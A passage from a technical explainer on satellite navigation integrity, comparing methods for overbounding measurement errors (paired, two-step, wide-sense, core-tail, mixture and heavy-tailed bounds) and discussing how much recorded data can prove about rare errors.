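This conversion loses some precision. Even for an exactly Gaussian error, the best choice of *t* gives a factor of 5.80 instead of 5.33, so the protection level is 9% too large. Rife and colleagues found that the method was inefficient for small offsets but better than the unshifted excess-mass bounds for large ones. It also does well in the two-peaked example, where a Gaussian moment bound with a standard deviation of 6.7 pixels and a mass barely above 1 gives a protection level of 109 pixels. No moment bound exists when the error's tails fall as slowly as an exponential or more slowly, because the averages become infinite.

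### Two steps instead of one

Blanch, Walter and Enge (2019) combine the pair with DeCleene's bound in *Gaussian Bounds of Sample Distributions for Integrity Analysis*. They first enclose the true error distribution between two intermediate distributions, each symmetric with a single peak at its centre, but not necessarily Gaussian. They then find a Gaussian CDF overbound for each intermediate distribution, with the same centre.

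The result depends on both theorems. By the paired theorem, the sums of the intermediate distributions enclose the position error. By DeCleene's theorem, the sum of the Gaussians overbounds the sum of the intermediate distributions, because all these distributions are symmetric and single-peaked about their centres. The position error is therefore no more likely to exceed the protection level on the right than the right intermediate sum is, and that sum is no more likely to exceed it than the Gaussian sum is. The same holds on the left. The provider broadcasts one shift and one standard deviation per measurement, each the larger of the values for the two sides, and does not send the intermediate distributions to the receiver.

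The Gaussian can now safely be wider than the intermediate distribution, which it couldn't be in a strict pair. But the intermediate distribution must still satisfy the paired inequalities. In the two-peaked example, it must reach at least as far right as the peak at 20 pixels. Because it is symmetric, it reaches equally far to the left of its centre, and on that side it must not extend beyond the main peak at zero. So its centre must be at least 10 pixels.

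Halving the shift in this way gives a standard deviation of 3.9 pixels and a protection level of 139. With a mass of 1.06 in the first step, no shift is needed. The Gaussian then needs a standard deviation of 7.9 pixels, and the protection level is 121 even after adjusting K for the extra mass.

Finding the intermediate distribution is the difficult part. In 2021, Blanch and colleagues represented its CDF by its values at many closely spaced points. Symmetry, a single peak and enclosure of the true distribution are all linear conditions on these values, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can be used to search for the best solution. Sometimes no distribution meets these conditions for the chosen shift and mass, and the provider has to increase one of them.

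A larger shift allows a smaller standard deviation, so the provider also has to balance the two. Blanch and colleagues studied this trade-off with twelve years of GPS orbit and clock errors. For six satellites, the required standard deviation fell by about a quarter of a unit for each unit of extra shift. Depending on the satellite geometry, a shift can affect the position up to √n times as much as a standard deviation of the same size. For typical geometries, they found that the smallest possible shift was generally best. The same is true in the two-peaked example, where each extra pixel of shift beyond 10 adds 8 pixels to the protection level, while the smaller standard deviation removes only about 6.

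Maliet and colleagues identify two practical problems. If receivers ignore the excess mass when computing K, the provider has to keep that mass very small, which leaves less freedom in the first step. Also, an independent reviewer who has only the data, the shift and the standard deviation can't easily verify the bound, because the proof depends on an intermediate distribution that the provider hasn't published.

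### Paying for a missing symmetry

The *wide-sense CDF overbound* of Maliet and colleagues omits the intermediate distribution. It uses two Gaussians with the same standard deviation, centred on −b and +b, where *b* is at least the distance of the true median from zero. For every point to the right of +b, the right Gaussian must have at least as much probability beyond that point as the true error has. The left Gaussian must meet the mirror-image condition to the left of −b. There is no condition between the two centres.

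This is as easy to check as DeCleene's definition, and a suitable standard deviation exists whenever the tails are no heavier than Gaussian. But without symmetry the bound does not survive addition, as with the hundred one-sided errors earlier. Maliet and colleagues therefore calculate how far the formula can fall short and multiply K by an *inflation factor* A:

A × K × σ + |S₁|b₁ + |S₂|b₂ + … + |Sₙ|bₙ.

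The derivation uses a pair of half-Gaussians. When *b* is zero, the wide-sense condition is equivalent to a paired overbound whose right member is zero half the time and otherwise the absolute value of a Gaussian draw. The left member is its mirror image. Paired overbounds of any shape still hold when errors are added, so a weighted sum of these half-Gaussians bounds the position error.

The tail of that sum depends on the weights, which the provider doesn't know, so Maliet and colleagues look for the worst case. They consider each possible number of nonzero half-Gaussians separately. For each number, a theorem about such sums shows that equal weights give the largest tail. They combine the cases according to their probabilities, find the value at which the combined tail probability equals the allowed risk, and divide that value by K. Because the worst weights differ from case to case, the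 factor is somewhat larger than necessary.

For K = 5, the factor is 1.08 with five errors, 1.14 with ten, 1.26 with twenty and 1.84 with a hundred. The factor decreases as K grows, so stricter risk requirements need less inflation. The count is of independent error sources, not satellites, so ten satellites with four separately bounded sources each give forty errors and a factor of 1.45. A designer who knows that some of the errors are symmetric and single-peaked can count those together as one.

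In the two-peaked example, the median is 0.01 pixels from zero, so the shift is negligible. The second peak contains 1% of the probability, and a Gaussian centred on zero needs a standard deviation of 7.9 pixels to stay above it everywhere. With the factor for ten errors, the protection level for the sum of eight is 137 pixels. If errors from the second peak occur only once in a billion images, the protection level falls to 57 pixels. The exact level is then 15 pixels, but the strict pair would still give 175.

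The table compares the methods and lists the protection level each gives for the eight errors when the second peak has a probability of 1%. The exact level is 83 pixels. All the methods require independent errors, and their Gaussian versions can't bound a tail that stays heavier than Gaussian however large the error is.

| Method | Condition on each error | Parameters per error | Main cost | Level in the example (pixels) |
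|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDF overbound | Symmetric, one peak, known centre | Standard deviation | Doesn't cover lopsided errors | Not applicable |
| Strict paired overbound | Any shape that fits between the two bounds | Shift, standard deviation | Very large shifts | 175 |
| Excess-mass pair | Any shape | Shift, standard deviation, mass | K grows with the number of errors; sensitive to outliers | 126 to 136 |
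| Moment bound | Any shape with tails lighter than exponential | Standard deviation, mass | K is 9% larger even for Gaussian errors | 109 |
| Two-step bound | Any shape for which an intermediate pair exists | Shift, standard deviation | Optimisation; hard to verify independently | 139, or 121 with a mass of 1.06 |
| Wide-sense bound | Any shape | Shift, standard deviation | Inflation depends on the risk and number of errors | 137 |

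The last few methods also give similar results outside this example. Maliet and colleagues tested excess-mass pairs, two-step bounds and wide-sense bounds on five days of satellite measurements from a station in Toulouse in June 2021. They divided each distance error by the standard deviation that the aviation standard assigns to it, so the following figures have no units.

For GPS, the median error was 0.23 below zero. The excess-mass pair needed a shift of 4.90 and a standard deviation of 3.80. The two-step method found no solution until the shift was increased to 1.60, about seven times the median offset, and then needed a standard deviation of 5.63. The wide-sense bound needed a shift of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 4.83, or about 6.1 after inflation for twenty errors. The Galileo errors were easier to bound, and the two-step method needed a shift of only 0.20.

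Despite these differences, the three methods gave very similar vertical protection levels, with the wide-sense bound giving slightly lower levels than the others. Maliet and colleagues caution against generalising from this test and suggest that finer tuning would probably improve the two-step bound.

The messages of at least one newer system, Advanced RAIM, have room for a shift and a standard deviation for every measurement. In this system, the receiver cross-checks satellites against each other, and the two numbers describe satellite orbit and clock errors. The provider still has to choose values that are valid for the true distribution, not just for the recorded data. Blanch and colleagues explicitly treat the sample as the true distribution and ignore sampling uncertainty, and Maliet and colleagues do the same in their test.

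Heavy tails remain a problem even when the distribution is known, because adding a second bound or extra mass does not change how quickly a Gaussian tail falls. Li and colleagues note that the two-step method still produces a large shift or a large standard deviation when an error has both an offset and heavy tails.

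## What can be done when tails are heavier than Gaussian?

Real satellite errors often follow a Gaussian in the middle but have *heavy tails*, meaning that large errors are more frequent than the Gaussian predicts. Li and colleagues recorded satellite signals in Hong Kong for an hour and fitted a Gaussian to the central 95% of the errors. It matched well between about −1.5 and 2 metres, but larger errors were clearly more frequent than predicted.

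Signal reflections are a common cause of heavy tails. *Principal Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed Error Bounding* (Yan, Zhong and Hsu, 2023) examined a year of data from two reference stations near Minneapolis. It found heavy tails for satellites 30 to 35 degrees above the horizon but not for those at 60 to 65 degrees, where reflections are rarer, and it recommends an ordinary Gaussian bound for the higher satellites. But satellite orbit and clock errors can have heavy tails too. *Integrity Monitoring with Non-Gaussian Nominal Errors for Safety-Critical GNSS Navigation* (Yan, 2025) found them for GPS and Galileo from 2020 to 2022.

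### Why every Gaussian eventually fails

Suppose an error exceeds x metres, in either direction, with probability e^(−x). The tail of a Gaussian falls roughly as e^(−x²/2σ²). However large σ is, x²/2σ² eventually exceeds x and keeps growing faster, so beyond some point the Gaussian's tail probability is smaller than the error's. So no Gaussian satisfies DeCleene's inequalities everywhere for this error, or for one with a power-law tail, which falls even more slowly.

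A Gaussian can still satisfy the inequalities up to a chosen point. This exponential error exceeds 16.1 metres once in ten million times, and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3.0 metres bounds it up to there. Extending the bound to 20.7 metres, which the error exceeds once in a billion times, requires a standard deviation of only 3.4 metres. A power-law error needs a much wider Gaussian. If the probability of exceeding x metres is 1/(1 + x)³, bounding the error down to the same two probabilities requires standard deviations of 40 and 164 metres.

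Trilles and colleagues place the chosen point where the probability of a larger error is below the integrity risk divided by the number of errors. The division is necessary because an error beyond its checked point could be any size, and one such error is enough to ruin the position. If a provider checks eight errors only as far as their one-in-ten-million points, the probabilities of the unchecked parts add up to 8×10⁻⁷.

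DeCleene's theorem doesn't cover such a partial check.

### Setting the tail aside

In 2004, Rife, Pullen and Pervan supplied the justification with *core overbounding*, which Trilles and colleagues call core-tail overbounding. It splits the bound into a *core*, usually a Gaussian, and a *tail* with a small total probability P. The provider assumes nothing else about the tail, so the calculation has to use the worst possible tail, with half of P at minus infinity and half at plus infinity.

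Let F be the CDF of the true error and F_C the CDF of the core, both with a median of zero. The condition is

(1 − P) × F_C(x) + P/2 ≥ F(x) for every x below 0,

with the inequality reversed from 0 upwards. Far to the left, F_C(x) vanishes but P/2 remains. Once the true error has less than P/2 of its probability beyond x, the condition therefore holds automatically, whatever the shape of the tail. The provider has to check the core only up to that point.

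The bound also holds for sums of errors. An infinite error behaves like a draw from an infinitely wide, flat distribution, which is symmetric and adds no second peak. DeCleene's theorem therefore still applies, as long as the true errors are symmetric with a single peak.

Now add *n* independent errors. All of them come from their cores with a probability of (1 − P)ⁿ, and in that case the bound on the position error is Gaussian. Otherwise at least one comes from its tail, and the bound on the position error may be infinite. The probability of this is

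T = 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, which is slightly less than nP.

Write g(K) for the probability that a Gaussian falls more than K standard deviations from its mean. The position error then exceeds K × σ with a probability of at most

(1 − T) × g(K) + T.

Setting this equal to the integrity risk R gives

g(K) = (R − T) / (1 − T).

A solution exists only if T is smaller than R, which in practice means that nP must be below the integrity risk. Otherwise, the tails alone use up all the allowed risk, and no finite protection level is large enough, because increasing K reduces g(K) but not T.

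For eight errors and an integrity risk of 2×10⁻⁷, P must be below 2.5×10⁻⁸, or one in 40 million. The table shows how K changes as P approaches this limit.

| Tail probability P of each error | Total for eight errors | K-factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.20 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 8×10⁻⁹ | 5.21 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 8×10⁻⁸ | 5.29 |
| 2×10⁻⁸ | 1.6×10⁻⁷ | 5.49 |
| 2.4×10⁻⁸ | 1.92×10⁻⁷ | 5.77 |
| 3×10⁻⁸ | 2.4×10⁻⁷ | Infinite |

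The tail barely increases the protection level until P is close to the limit, and then the protection level becomes infinite quite suddenly. If the designer reserves half of the 2×10⁻⁷ for failures, as in the satellite approach described earlier, the limit drops to 1.25×10⁻⁸.

The same method works for paired bounds. The right bound puts its whole tail at plus infinity and the left bound at minus infinity, so each side needs its own allowance. This solves the earlier problem of the pixel error with a second peak at 20 pixels when that peak is rare enough. If it occurs once in a billion images, the provider can set P to 10⁻⁹ and use two standard Gaussians with no shift as the core. For the sum of eight errors and a total risk of 10⁻⁷, the protection level is then 15.2 pixels, almost exactly the true value, whereas the strict pair gave 175. But if the peak occurs once in ten million images,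 the tails of the eight errors total 8×10⁻⁷, which exceeds the total risk, so the protection level is infinite. The exact level is about 23 pixels because the peak is only 20 pixels away, but core-tail overbounding treats every tail error as infinite.

The harder problem is showing that P is small enough. Observing no tail error in about 120 million independent samples would show, with 95% confidence, that P is below 2.5×10⁻⁸. At one independent sample every 360 seconds, collecting them from one satellite signal at one station would take nearly 1,400 years. Trilles and colleagues say that this is why engineers rarely use core-tail overbounding, and that they often simply assume the Gaussian bound holds to infinity. The theory is still valuable because it shows that an unknown tail is harmless if its probability is far below the integrity risk, which is what the Gaussian assumption has to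 ensure.

The alternative is to treat the remainder as faults. According to *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation*, the nominal error models in Advanced RAIM are valid 99.999% of the time. The remaining probability of 10⁻⁵ is 400 times what core-tail overbounding allows with eight errors, so the receiver has to cover it by checking satellites against each other.

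### Gaussian mixtures

A designer can also model the tail explicitly with a bound that isn't Gaussian. A *Gaussian mixture* draws each error at random from one of several Gaussians. The errors of the overhead satellite in the earlier example follow a mixture of two, because their standard deviation is occasionally 5 metres instead of 1. If the receiver used this mixture as the bound, it would get the exact protection level of 39 metres instead of 54.

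A mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero is symmetric and has a single peak. If it overbounds each error, and the true errors are also symmetric with a single peak, DeCleene's theorem implies a bound on the position error. Far enough out, the mixture falls as fast as its widest Gaussian, so it can't bound an exponential tail everywhere either. Its advantage over a single Gaussian is that the middle of the bound can be narrower than the tails.

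Finding a mixture that is a valid bound is difficult. The standard fitting method, expectation-maximisation, searches for the mixture that makes the recorded errors most probable. Most of those errors are small, so the fit depends mainly on the small errors. With a month of the Minneapolis data, Yan and colleagues found that the fitted mixture had too little probability in the tails, starting at points between 4 and 5 metres. Widening a mixture is also harder than widening a Gaussian, because a mixture has several parameters and it is hard to tell whether one mixture overbounds another. Li and colleagues describe the search for a mixture bound as manual trial and error.

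### A discrete envelope

Most bounds are continuous, but *Overbounding Revisited* (Rife and Pervan, 2012) proposed a discrete one, the *navigation discrete envelope* (NavDEN). Its left and right bounds put all their probability on evenly spaced points, so their CDFs are staircases. The steps follow a shifted Gaussian in the middle, but the tails are heavier than Gaussian to allow for more frequent large errors.

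The designer fits the envelope by choosing the spacing, the shift, where the flare begins and ends, and how strongly it curves, so that the two staircases enclose the recorded CDF. Li and colleagues used nine parameters for their Hong Kong data, including a spacing of 20 centimetres and a shift of four steps.

NavDEN is a paired overbound, so it still holds when errors are added, even if they aren't centred or symmetric. But the receiver has to do more work, because each weight in the position calculation stretches the staircase by a different amount, and the receiver must round the points outwards to a common spacing before it can combine them. In the Hong Kong test, the envelope was very tight for errors between 2 and 11 metres but looser beyond 12 metres, where its tails fall slowly. The protection levels were about a third lower than those from the two-step Gaussian method.

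### The Principal Gaussian overbound

Yan and colleagues build a bound from a fitted mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero, a narrow one with most of the probability and a wide one with the rest. Errors close to zero most likely come from the narrow Gaussian, and errors far from zero from the wide one. They divide the error range at the point where an error is equally likely to come from either, or closer to zero if the wide Gaussian still noticeably affects the shape of the middle.

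Beyond the dividing point, the overbound keeps only the wide Gaussian, scaled up until it has as much probability in that region as the whole mixture. The narrow Gaussian's tail falls faster, so beyond any point farther out, the scaled Gaussian has at least as much probability as the mixture. Inside the dividing point, the overbound keeps the narrow Gaussian and replaces the wide one with a constant density. The wide Gaussian was highest at zero, so flattening it moves probability outwards, as an overbound requires.

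In their example, 90% of errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and the other 10% have a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. The dividing point is just over 1 metre from zero. Beyond that point, the wide Gaussian's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.16, and the constant density inside it is about 0.024 per metre.

This bounds the fitted mixture but not necessarily the recorded errors, so Yan and colleagues increase the standard deviations in steps of 1% until every recorded error also satisfies the inequalities. The resulting bound is symmetric and has a single peak, so it meets DeCleene's conditions. But the theorem also needs the true errors to meet those conditions. Yan and colleagues prove that the fitted mixture does, but their Hong Kong errors had a much heavier tail on the left than on the right, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the position bound for those errors.

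The method also fails if the errors aren't centred on zero. The average error in Hong Kong was −0.26 metres for satellites 40 to 45 degrees above the horizon. Widening the bound couldn't help, because its median would stay at zero while that of the errors is negative.

Adding such bounds requires numerical convolution, which Blanch and colleagues expected to be too demanding for receivers. Yan and colleagues compute it with the fast Fourier transform, which turns convolution into multiplication, and round the CDF outwards so that the discrete version remains an overbound. With fifteen measurements, the calculation took 0.08 seconds on a laptop.

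They tested the method on 57 minutes of signals recorded near the sea in Hong Kong, with an integrity risk of 10⁻⁹. On average, the vertical protection level was 78.6% lower than with the two-step Gaussian bound. That figure is hard to reconcile with the parameters they list. For fifteen measurements with equal weights, the fitted mixture itself gives a protection level 59% below the two-step one, and no valid overbound of the mixture can give a lower one. Either reduction is substantial, but it depends on having many measurements. With one measurement, the reduction is about 7%, because a single error from the wide Gaussian determines the protection level.

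*Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller but still useful gain in a larger simulation of Advanced RAIM around the world, with errors based on real data. With GPS and Galileo together, non-Gaussian bounds kept the vertical protection level below 40 metres, while Gaussian bounds gave more than 60 because of Galileo's heavy tails. With GPS alone, the levels at the 99.5th percentile were about 45 metres with non-Gaussian bounds and 50 with Gaussian bounds. With both systems and an alert limit of 35 metres, the non-Gaussian version operated normally more than 92% of the time.

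### The Cauchy-Gaussian overbound

Li and colleagues use a heavy-tailed distribution for the middle of the bound and a Gaussian for the tails. The *Cauchy distribution* is a bell curve with a sharp peak and tails so heavy that the probability of exceeding a large x falls only in proportion to 1/x. A Cauchy bound can therefore follow the middle of a heavy-tailed error closely, because it doesn't need to be wide to have enough probability further out. But it would be useless on its own, because with a scale of 0.83 metres, the value in their example, a Cauchy error exceeds 5,000 kilometres once in ten million.

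For errors that are symmetric about zero with a single peak, Li and colleagues find the narrowest Cauchy distribution and the narrowest Gaussian that satisfy DeCleene's inequalities. At each point they use whichever has less probability farther from zero than that point, which is the Cauchy in the middle and the Gaussian in the tails.

Switching directly from one CDF to the other would make the density jump up, creating extra peaks and breaking DeCleene's condition. Li and colleagues join the two CDFs with a straight line that touches both, which gives a constant density along the line. On the right-hand side, the CDF of a single-peaked error curves downwards, so it stays above any straight line between two points below it. The joined curve is therefore an overbound, and it remains one when errors are added together.

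They tested this version on simulated errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre in 90% of cases and 10 metres in the rest. Over a simulated day with GPS and Galileo, the vertical protection level was on average 15% lower than with DeCleene's single Gaussian overbound. The reduction ranged from 7% to 26%.

But neither bound in this comparison is valid everywhere. Both have tails from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 8.72 metres, presumably because Li and colleagues fitted it to a finite sample. A tenth of the errors come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 metres, so errors beyond about 37 metres are more likely than the bounds allow. Core-tail overbounding could cover the gap only with a P of about 2×10⁻⁶ for each error, far above the test's integrity risk of 10⁻⁹. The 15% indicates how much tighter the new shape is, but the protection levels are not guaranteed.

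For errors that are off centre or lopsided, Li and colleagues use a pair of bounds. They first fit a right bound that is Gaussian to the left of its centre and Cauchy to the right, and use its mirror image as the left bound. The light Gaussian side avoids the very large shift that a pure Cauchy pair would need. They then fit an ordinary Gaussian pair and again keep the tighter bound at each point. The result, like NavDEN, is a paired overbound, so it remains valid when errors are added, without needing straight-line joins.

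The Hong Kong recording provided 4,562 errors from satellites 30 to 35 degrees above the horizon. On this data, the average vertical protection level was 21% lower than with NavDEN and 47.7% lower than with the two-step Gaussian bound.

Much of the gain over the two-step bound comes from the ordinary Gaussian pair rather than the Cauchy distribution. The two-step method gave a shift of 4.50 metres and a standard deviation of 3.54 metres, while the Gaussian pair had a shift of 5.00 metres and a standard deviation of 1.71 metres. For six measurements with equal weights, that pair alone would reduce the protection level by 30%. This reduction is possible because Li and colleagues check the paired inequalities only over the range of the recorded errors.

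The vertical error stayed below the protection level throughout the recording, but an hour of data is weak evidence about a risk of 10⁻⁹. A sample of 4,562 errors is unlikely to include events with a probability much below 2×10⁻⁴. Li and colleagues chose a Gaussian for the bound beyond the largest recorded error, and the protection level depends heavily on that choice. The bound is also difficult to broadcast because it has at least four parameters per error, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is a problem for low-capacity channels.

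### Extrapolating from the largest errors

Extreme-value theory offers a less arbitrary way to extend a tail beyond the data. Choose a high threshold u and look only at the errors that exceed it. For almost all continuous distributions, the amount y by which they exceed the threshold approaches a *generalised Pareto distribution* as u increases:

P(error > u + y, given error > u) ≈ (1 + γy/β)^(−1/γ).

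The scale β measures how far the errors typically reach beyond the threshold, and the shape γ determines how heavy the tail is. The tail is a power law if γ is positive and exponential if γ is zero. If γ is negative, no error can exceed u + β/|γ|.

Larson, Gebre-Egziabher and Rife used this result in 2019 to construct the *Gaussian-Pareto overbound*, which has a Gaussian middle and a separately fitted Pareto tail on each side. In the comparisons by Yan and colleagues, this overbound followed the recorded tails more closely than either the Principal Gaussian or the two-step bound.

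The theorem describes a limit, so the designer has to assume that the chosen threshold is high enough for the formula to be accurate. The designer also has to assume that unseen errors follow the same pattern as the recorded ones. A mechanism that produces a 20-metre error once in ten million times may not have affected any of the recorded errors, in which case the fit can't account for it.

The fitted shape, γ, can also be unstable. With one month of Minneapolis data for satellites 30 to 35 degrees above the horizon, Yan and colleagues list negative shapes on both sides, which would make errors above about 14 metres impossible. With a full year of data, both shapes are positive and there is no upper limit. The thresholds also rose from about 2 metres to between 4 and 5 metres, so the extra data may not be the only reason for the change. For the Hong Kong data, the shape on the right is 0.31.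 In such a tail, each tenfold drop in probability roughly doubles the error, so a small mistake in γ greatly changes the error predicted at a probability of 10⁻⁹.

Adding errors together is another obstacle, because the separate fits generally give the two sides different tails, and the bound then lacks the symmetry that DeCleene's theorem requires. Li and colleagues note that nobody has proved that the Gaussian-Pareto overbound still holds after convolution, and Yan and colleagues therefore left it out of their comparison of protection levels.

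## Why are satellite errors believed to stay within their bounds?

Every method so far starts from a bound on the error in each measurement and uses it to bound the error in the position. If the measurement bound is wrong, the protection level can be too small even when the calculation is correct. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists what an integrity argument has to assume: models of the nominal errors, the dependence between errors, the kinds of fault that can occur, and how often each occurs. A receiver can't check any of these in flight, so the evidence for them has to exist before takeoff.

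### A cause for each error

According to Maliet and colleagues, satellite providers usually break the distance error into receiver noise, reflections, orbit and clock errors, and the two atmospheric delays, and study each separately. Each has a known physical cause, so providers can predict roughly how large the error should be and what makes it larger.

The delay in the lower atmosphere is a good example. A signal from a satellite near the horizon crosses much more air than one from overhead. García Crespillo, Joerger and Langel, in *Overbounding GNSS/INS Integration with Uncertain GNSS Gauss-Markov Error Parameters*, use the standard aviation model, in which the delay that remains after correction has a standard deviation of 12 centimetres overhead. At an elevation of θ, the model multiplies this by

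1.001 / √(0.002001 + sin²θ),

which gives 24 centimetres at 30 degrees and 67 centimetres at 10 degrees. For reflections, the standard deviation in metres is proportional to 0.13 + 0.53e^(−θ/10), with θ in degrees, so it is about two and a half times larger at 10 degrees than overhead.

Engineers use these models to decide how to sort their data. If they pooled errors from all elevations, the mixture would have heavier tails than the errors at any single elevation, so they either bin the errors by elevation or divide each by its predicted standard deviation. *Robust Modeling of GNSS Orbit and Clock Error Dynamics* sorts three years of data by the type of atomic clock on the satellite, because rubidium and caesium clocks drift differently.

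Sometimes the system can also test the model while it is in use. WAAS assumes that the ionospheric delay varies across a region like a tilted plane, and a chi-squared test measures how far the stations' readings depart from that plane. According to *WAAS and the Ionosphere*, the test reliably detects a disturbance that the stations have sampled well. A disturbance that falls between stations is harder to detect.

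### What the records can prove

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has monitored satellite errors, and its *ARAIM Performance Analysis (PAN) Report #14* covers GPS from January 2008 to June 2023 and Galileo from January 2020. A plot in the navigation magazine Coordinates shows GPS errors from 2008 to 2014, each divided by the standard deviation that the satellite broadcast at the time. For every type of GPS satellite in the plot, large errors are rarer than a standard Gaussian predicts.

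This is good evidence about the errors that occurred, but how much does it prove about rarer ones? Suppose an error exceeds its bound with probability p, and *n* independent samples contain no such error. The probability of that clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). It falls to 5% when np = 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So with 95% confidence, the data show only that

p < 3/n.

To show that p is below 10⁻⁷, a provider needs about thirty million independent samples with no exceedances. At one sample every 360 seconds, the spacing that ICAO's experts chose, a single station would need about 340 years to collect them.

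The problem is even harder than this, because a system with a true rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ would have only a 5% chance of getting through thirty million samples without an exceedance. For a 95% chance of passing, a system would need a true rate nearly sixty times lower.

The same arithmetic shows which of the assumed fault rates can be tested against operating records. FAA's *ARAIM Performance Analysis Report* (2021) lists a probability of 10⁻⁵ for a fault on a single GPS satellite and 10⁻⁸ for a common-cause fault, which affects several satellites at once, with faults lasting an hour on average. It reports no faults in the quarter it covers, but this is weak evidence because thirty satellites would produce only about 0.7 faults per quarter at the specified rate. Over the fifteen and a half years from 2008 to mid-2023, they would produce about forty, so a record of that length can test the single-satellite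 figure. The same period contains only 136,000 hours, so even a record with no common-cause faults would limit their probability only to about 2×10⁻⁵, and the figure of 10⁻⁸ has to rest on how the satellites and their control system are built and run.

Newer constellations have less data to support their bounds. Alonso Alonso's *Galileo Broadcast Ephemeris and Clock Errors and Observed Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* analyses Galileo from January 2017 to July 2022 and describes a period of more than five years as only starting to become statistically significant. The *ARAIM Milestone 2 Report* adds that fault rates may be higher while a constellation is new, so GPS's record can't simply be applied to another system.

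### Why a million readings may be a few hundred samples

A receiver can record an error every second, but most of those readings repeat what the previous one showed. An error has a *correlation time* τ, the time it takes for the correlation between two readings to fall to about 37%. García Crespillo, Joerger and Langel list the ranges that they assume for each source:

| Error source | Correlation time |
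|---|---|
| GPS orbit and clock | 4 to 50 hours |
| Galileo orbit and clock | 2 to 38 hours |
| Lower atmosphere | 15 to 45 minutes |
| Reflections | 10 seconds to 15 minutes |

Receivers at ground stations commonly smooth their measurements over 100 seconds, which adds correlation between nearby samples. Shively, in *A Comparison of LAAS Error Bounding Concepts*, therefore assumes that samples are at least 200 seconds apart. He also assumes that engineers skip days between recording sessions, because reflections can repeat from one day to the next.

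If the same rule of two correlation times applies to GPS orbit and clock errors, samples must be 8 to 100 hours apart to be independent. Thirty satellites would then provide between 2,600 and 33,000 independent samples a year, and collecting thirty million would take between 900 and 11,000 years. Heng, Gao and colleagues mined 400 million navigation messages in *Digging into GPS Integrity*, but those messages contain far fewer independent errors.

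Advanced RAIM needs less data, because its nominal error models have to hold only 99.999% of the time. Showing this requires 300,000 independent samples, which amount to 9 years of GPS data if the errors change quickly and 114 years if they change slowly. The existing record is longer than 9 years but far shorter than 114.

### Inflating the standard deviation

Providers can't observe the far tail, so they assume a shape for it and broadcast the measured standard deviation multiplied by an *inflation factor*. Shively compares five ways to choose this factor for the Local Area Augmentation System (LAAS), an American system in which a ground station at an airport broadcasts corrections to nearby aircraft.

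LAAS computes a protection level of 5.81 standard deviations for the case where all its reference receivers are working. A Gaussian error exceeds this with a probability of 6.25×10⁻⁹. Another protection level, for a fault in one receiver, uses a multiplier of only 2.90. Shively expects about 25,000 independent samples per year for each elevation bin. If the errors are Gaussian, a sample of that size has about a 90% chance of containing a value beyond 3.72 standard deviations, but only a 20% chance of containing one beyond 4.27. A year of data can therefore check the multiplier of 2.90 but not the multiplier of 5.81. By the 3/n rule, checking 5.81 would take about 19,000 years of data.

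The simplest method assumes that the whole distribution is Gaussian. The only uncertainty is then in the standard deviation, which is inflated because it was measured from a finite sample. For 90% confidence, which Shively uses throughout, the inflation factor is about 1.1 with 100 samples and less than 1.02 with more than 2,000. But Shively notes that every data set so far had needed more inflation than this.

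Two other methods assume a Gaussian only for the tail and set its width from the largest errors rather than all of them. One counts the errors beyond 2.9 measured standard deviations, calculates a plausible upper limit on their true probability, and finds the Gaussian with that tail probability. If 10,000 samples contain the expected 20 such errors, the limit is about 2.7×10⁻³ and the factor is 1.04. The other method uses the largest error in the sample, which is typically about 4.0 standard deviations in 10,000 samples. No sample exceeds it, but at 90% confidence the true probability of a larger error could still be as high as 2.3×10⁻⁴. A Gaussian has that probability beyond 3.68 standard deviations, so the factor is 4.0/3.68, or 1.09.

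Shively's point about the largest error also applies to the common charts that plot recorded errors beneath an inflated Gaussian and stop at the last data point. Such a chart doesn't show how much confidence the bound deserves unless someone first raises the recorded probabilities to allow for sample size. The same caution applies to the GPS errors from 2008 to 2014, which look reassuring on this kind of chart.

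The remaining methods allow heavier tails. Shively thinks it most plausible that the data are a mixture of Gaussians, because engineers pool errors from different directions, and sometimes from different satellites, to get enough samples. In his example, half the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and half have a standard deviation of 1.5. The pooled standard deviation is

√((0.5² + 1.5²)/2) = 1.12.

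The true probability of exceeding 5.81 times the pooled standard deviation is over a thousand times higher than under a Gaussian with that standard deviation. Shively bounds the mixture with its wider Gaussian, so the inflation factor is 1.5/1.12 = 1.34, before any allowance for sampling. Sorting the data more carefully reduces the inflation a provider needs. If better sorting had brought the two standard deviations to 0.9 and 1.1, the factor would be 1.09.

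The most cautious method assumes that each receiver's errors are Gaussian up to a chosen point, such as 2.58 standard deviations, and that the tail falls exponentially beyond it. If this tail joins the Gaussian smoothly, a single receiver needs a factor of about 1.29 even with unlimited data. With realistic sample sizes the factor is much larger, because the provider must confirm both the height and the total probability of the tail from few large errors. Averaging three receivers reduces the factor somewhat, but Shively still finds it significantly larger than with the other four methods.

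The same data can therefore lead to inflation factors of 1.01 or well over 1.3, depending on what is assumed about errors that nobody has seen. According to Inside GNSS, when a provider chooses the inflation from data, nothing guarantees that the position bound holds at the required probability, and the conditions behind the theorems can usually only be "asserted".

### Removing faulty signals

Ground monitors reduce how much the assumed tail of the error distribution has to cover. GPS was not designed for safety-critical use and occasionally gives misleading information. According to *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)*, engineers first imagined a network of ground stations to warn users when a satellite's signal was wrong, and later realised that the same network could correct the errors. The trade magazine GPS World reports that the resulting system flags unsafe measurements for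 receivers to exclude and provides a bounding standard deviation for each of the rest.

Each monitoring station stands at a surveyed position, so it can calculate its true distance to a satellite and compare this with the measured distance. This lets it detect signal errors that would also affect an aircraft. It can't detect reflections from the aircraft or noise in the aircraft's receiver, so the bounds on those errors still depend entirely on models and data.

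A monitor also needs a *threat model*, which is a description of the events that could harm the user. A US National Academies account of the WAAS safety case describes threat models as the most important requirement and the one that was originally most lacking. According to the same account, careful analysis has to take priority over anecdotal evidence because very small probabilities are unintuitive. Years without an incident are reassuring, but a threat could still be missing from the model.

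### Errors that persist

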